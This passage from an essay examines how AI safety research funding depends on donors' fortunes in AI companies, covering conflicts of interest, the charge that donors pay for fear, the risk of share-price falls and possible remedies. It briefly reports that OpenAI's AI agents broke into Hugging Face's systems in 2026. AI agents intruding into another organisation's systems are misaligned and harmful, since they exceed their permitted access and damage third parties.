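3. Donors give less to research that could cost them money, or researchers soften it to keep their funding.

Some proposals would clearly cost the companies money. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, want to tax AI revenue progressively. If such a tax permanently took a tenth of Anthropic's after-tax profits and nothing else changed, its shares should lose about a tenth of their value. The co-founders' pledge would then be worth $11 billion less, a loss six times what private funders may give to AI safety in 2026. A donor could dislike the tax only because it would leave less money for charity. Other proposals might help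 the companies, because a government may be more willing to buy an AI model after outsiders have checked it for secret loyalties.

The donors vary widely in how much they depend on AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation depends on one company for $130 billion, and Tallinn probably has most of his wealth in another. Longterm Wiki puts Moskovitz's fortune at about $17 billion in 2025, so the $500 million in Anthropic shares was equivalent to about 3% of it. But he made his first fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also builds AI. If he has kept a lot of Meta shares, he depends on AI companies much more than that figure suggests. Vitalik Buterin, whose gift pays for most of the Future of Life Institute's work, made his fortune in cryptocurrency.

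The claim that donors avoid funding critics is the weakest premise. Tallinn's money has gone to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose warnings about superintelligence would severely hurt AI companies' share prices if governments acted on them. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for starting safety inspections at leading AI companies. In 2026 he and Moskovitz both supported ACS Research, some of whose members co-wrote the paper that proposes the tax on AI revenue.

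Coefficient Giving's best-known grant of this kind was $36 million to Redwood Research in November 2025. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside organisations to analyse the attack. Alexander Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise would not exist without philanthropy. However, Moskovitz's and Tallinn's known investments are in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, so an equally large grant to people investigating Anthropic would be a harder test of their independence.

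These donors' records show less research on ownership. None of the 25 grant titles from Coefficient Giving's 2025 list mentions power, and the clearest example of a grant for antitrust research came from the Future of Life Institute. A conflict of interest would produce this gap, but shared ideas about which problems matter could too. The institute's round on power concentration had a similar gap even though cryptocurrency money paid for most of it, since none of the nine projects the institute described was about redistribution.

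Grant lists can't show whether researchers soften their conclusions. One could compare the recommendations of researchers funded by AI fortunes with those of researchers funded by the Ford Foundation, but any difference might come from which researchers each funder chose. Studies of industry-funded medicine have the same problem.

Grantmakers may also think about money they hope to attract. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth. A grantmaker who wants to advise thousands of newly rich employees has a reason not to fund a campaign against their employer, even if Moskovitz wouldn't object. Berger rejects the label "Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't think his organisation has the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. The 2025 share transfer supports his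 view as far as personal profit is concerned, but it doesn't remove the incentive to please future donors.

AI companies have begun to pay for research on structural questions, including Google through the joint call on cooperative AI. Anthropic committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers, 50 times as much as the Future of Life Institute's round on power concentration. In June, Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's argument that nobody can understand the disruption without studying it and publishing the results. That is a good reason to fund the research, but a company that picks the questions may prefer to study how to retrain displaced workers and leave others to ask whether a few companies should own the systems that replaced them.

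### The charge that donors pay for fear

David Sacks made almost the opposite complaint when he cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research and alleged that somebody had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. On this view, the donors have paid for too much criticism.

By the autumn of 2026, critics were also attacking the donors' moral views. Olson reports that the Trump White House had sharply criticised effective altruism, and that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, had circulated a 2010 blog post by Amodei. In it, Amodei judged an adult's death to be "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". That judgement has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, though readers may find it offensive.

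In response, Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving's early grants for AI safety look prescient, and that his colleagues had predicted years ago what is happening now. He accepts that looking weird is a drawback, but he thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical case but that neither voters nor markets would fund.

The Hugging Face attack is some support for Berger, because AI agents did break into another organisation's systems. It doesn't show whether forecasts of human extinction are exaggerated, and donors could have funded both good and bad predictions.

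Sacks's charge also needs a motive. Somebody with billions in Anthropic shares would ordinarily lose money by frightening the public into demanding strict rules, but he could gain if the rules hurt Anthropic's competitors more. For example, a requirement that costs $100 million a year would hardly affect a company worth $1.5 trillion but would ruin most start-ups. This suspicion is reasonable for some regulations, but it doesn't fit Tallinn's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute well, because a halt to building superintelligence would hurt Anthropic as much as anyone.

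Sacks and the people who worry about conflicts of interest could both be partly right. Donors might pay for too many warnings about runaway AI and too little research on who owns it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round is consistent with the second concern, since groups that mainly study power got about 3% of the money. Grant data can't establish whether the warnings are excessive, because that depends on how dangerous AI is.

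Pillai suspects that AI companies give money away to protect their reputations, because they expect people to blame them for unemployment and for the resources that data centres use. If so, they would probably prefer to fund help that the public notices, and research on power concentration could stay underfunded even if nobody at the companies objected to it.

### What happens if AI shares fall

Suppose four donors each have $1 billion, with 60% of it in one company's shares, and each gives away 5% of their wealth every year. Together they give $200 million a year.

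- If they own companies in four different industries and one company's shares fall by 70%, one donor loses $420 million. The group's annual giving falls to $179 million.
- If they all own the same AI company and its shares fall by 70%, each donor is left with $580 million. Annual giving falls to $116 million.

Both groups have four donors, so they would score as equally concentrated on the Herfindahl index before the fall. The index doesn't capture this danger because it measures only how much each donor gives, regardless of where the money came from.

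Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market show how quickly such fortunes can change. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell as low as $73.85 the following week, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). From that low to the 30 November close, the company's 5% pledge rose in value from about $67 billion to $96 billion. The increase is roughly 16 times the total private funders may give to AI safety in 2026.

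*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding depends on how much AI companies are worth. This describes the expected new money better than the money already given. Most of what Coefficient Giving has spent came from a fortune made at Facebook, and Redwood got its $36 million a year before Anthropic listed.

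Why the shares fall also matters. If they fall because AI stops improving, the field loses money as its subject becomes less urgent. But if they fall because a government seizes control of an AI company or regulators break one up, researchers would lose funding when people most needed their advice. A study that persuaded governments to tax AI heavily would also reduce the wealth that had paid for it.

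In October 2026, Austin Chen listed the risk of a crash first among his open questions for grantmakers. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much funding Anthropic's donors would bring, because they are individuals who will make their own decisions. Cameron Meyer Shorb, whose nonprofit funds research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. He expects midsize donors to matter a lot.

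Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund disappeared when FTX collapsed in 2022. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) describes the effective altruism movement as still reckoning with that collapse. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic, but the $884 million raised by selling that stake in 2024 went to repay customers, so the fund's grantees did not benefit from the profit. Fraud caused FTX's collapse. A fall in AI shares would be less sudden for most recipients, but it could affect several funders at once.

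### Remedies and how they have worked

A donor can reduce both problems by selling shares and giving a research institute an endowment to invest across many industries. At a 5% spending rate, an endowment of $80 million would pay for a $4 million round on power concentration every year. An endowment of that size is about 0.07% of the value of the Anthropic co-founders' pledge at the listing price.

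Buterin's unconditional gift to the Future of Life Institute is the closest thing to a trial. It made the institute independent of other donors but exposed it to large investment losses in 2022. An endowment also doesn't guarantee generous spending. Collins and colleagues found that the typical American foundation with more than $1 billion paid out 5.1% of its assets in 2024, barely above the legal minimum of 5%. The Lilly Endowment's assets have more than doubled since 2022 because of the popularity of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, but it paid out only 3% in 2024.

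Pooled funds have brought in more donors, mostly for other causes. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, outside donors gave more than $300 million on Coefficient Giving's advice over about two years, mainly for global health. Its multi-donor funds include one of $125 million for reducing lead exposure and one of $120 million for economic growth. Tuna told Stanford PACS that more donors are joining all the time. If many of them work at Anthropic, their money will make Coefficient Giving less dependent on Tuna and Moskovitz but more dependent on Anthropic's share price.

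Matching pledges can raise money quickly from people at AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a donor offered to match $250,000 in gifts to a campaign by FarmKind, an animal welfare charity, and that other people claimed the whole match in less than two days. The organisers held dinners at companies including OpenAI, and the campaign raised $2.3 million. Nobody knows whether a campaign to restrict those companies would do as well at similar dinners.

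Anthropic used to match early employees' donations three to one, so a gift of $10,000 became $40,000. An employee could use such a match to support one of the company's critics, but matching by an AI company makes recipients more exposed to its share price. Tallinn's matching pledges protect them better, because organisations such as ACS have to find other donors to collect the money.

Independent evaluators have the best record so far of funding research on power concentration. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom and Fairness evaluators supplied about 90% of the money for the three groups most focused on the subject. Tallinn still influences how much money each evaluator controls, but someone who owns no AI shares could take over that role at almost no cost.

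Public money would remove the dependence on AI fortunes. A critic quoted by Fortune wants governments to do their own research on AI's benefits and harms instead of leaving it to the companies. Britain's research agency ARIA already funds some work on how AI systems interact. Berger thinks governments move too slowly to do this alone and notes that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. He hopes regulators will later hire people trained with philanthropic money.

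Governments have conflicts of interest too. Officials may not want to fund a study of how their own leaders could use AI to stay in power, and a country that relies on taxes from AI companies may not want to weaken those companies. Private donors are probably the safer source of money for research on coups. Research on how to tax or break up AI companies is probably better funded by a public agency, or by a foundation that has sold its AI shares.
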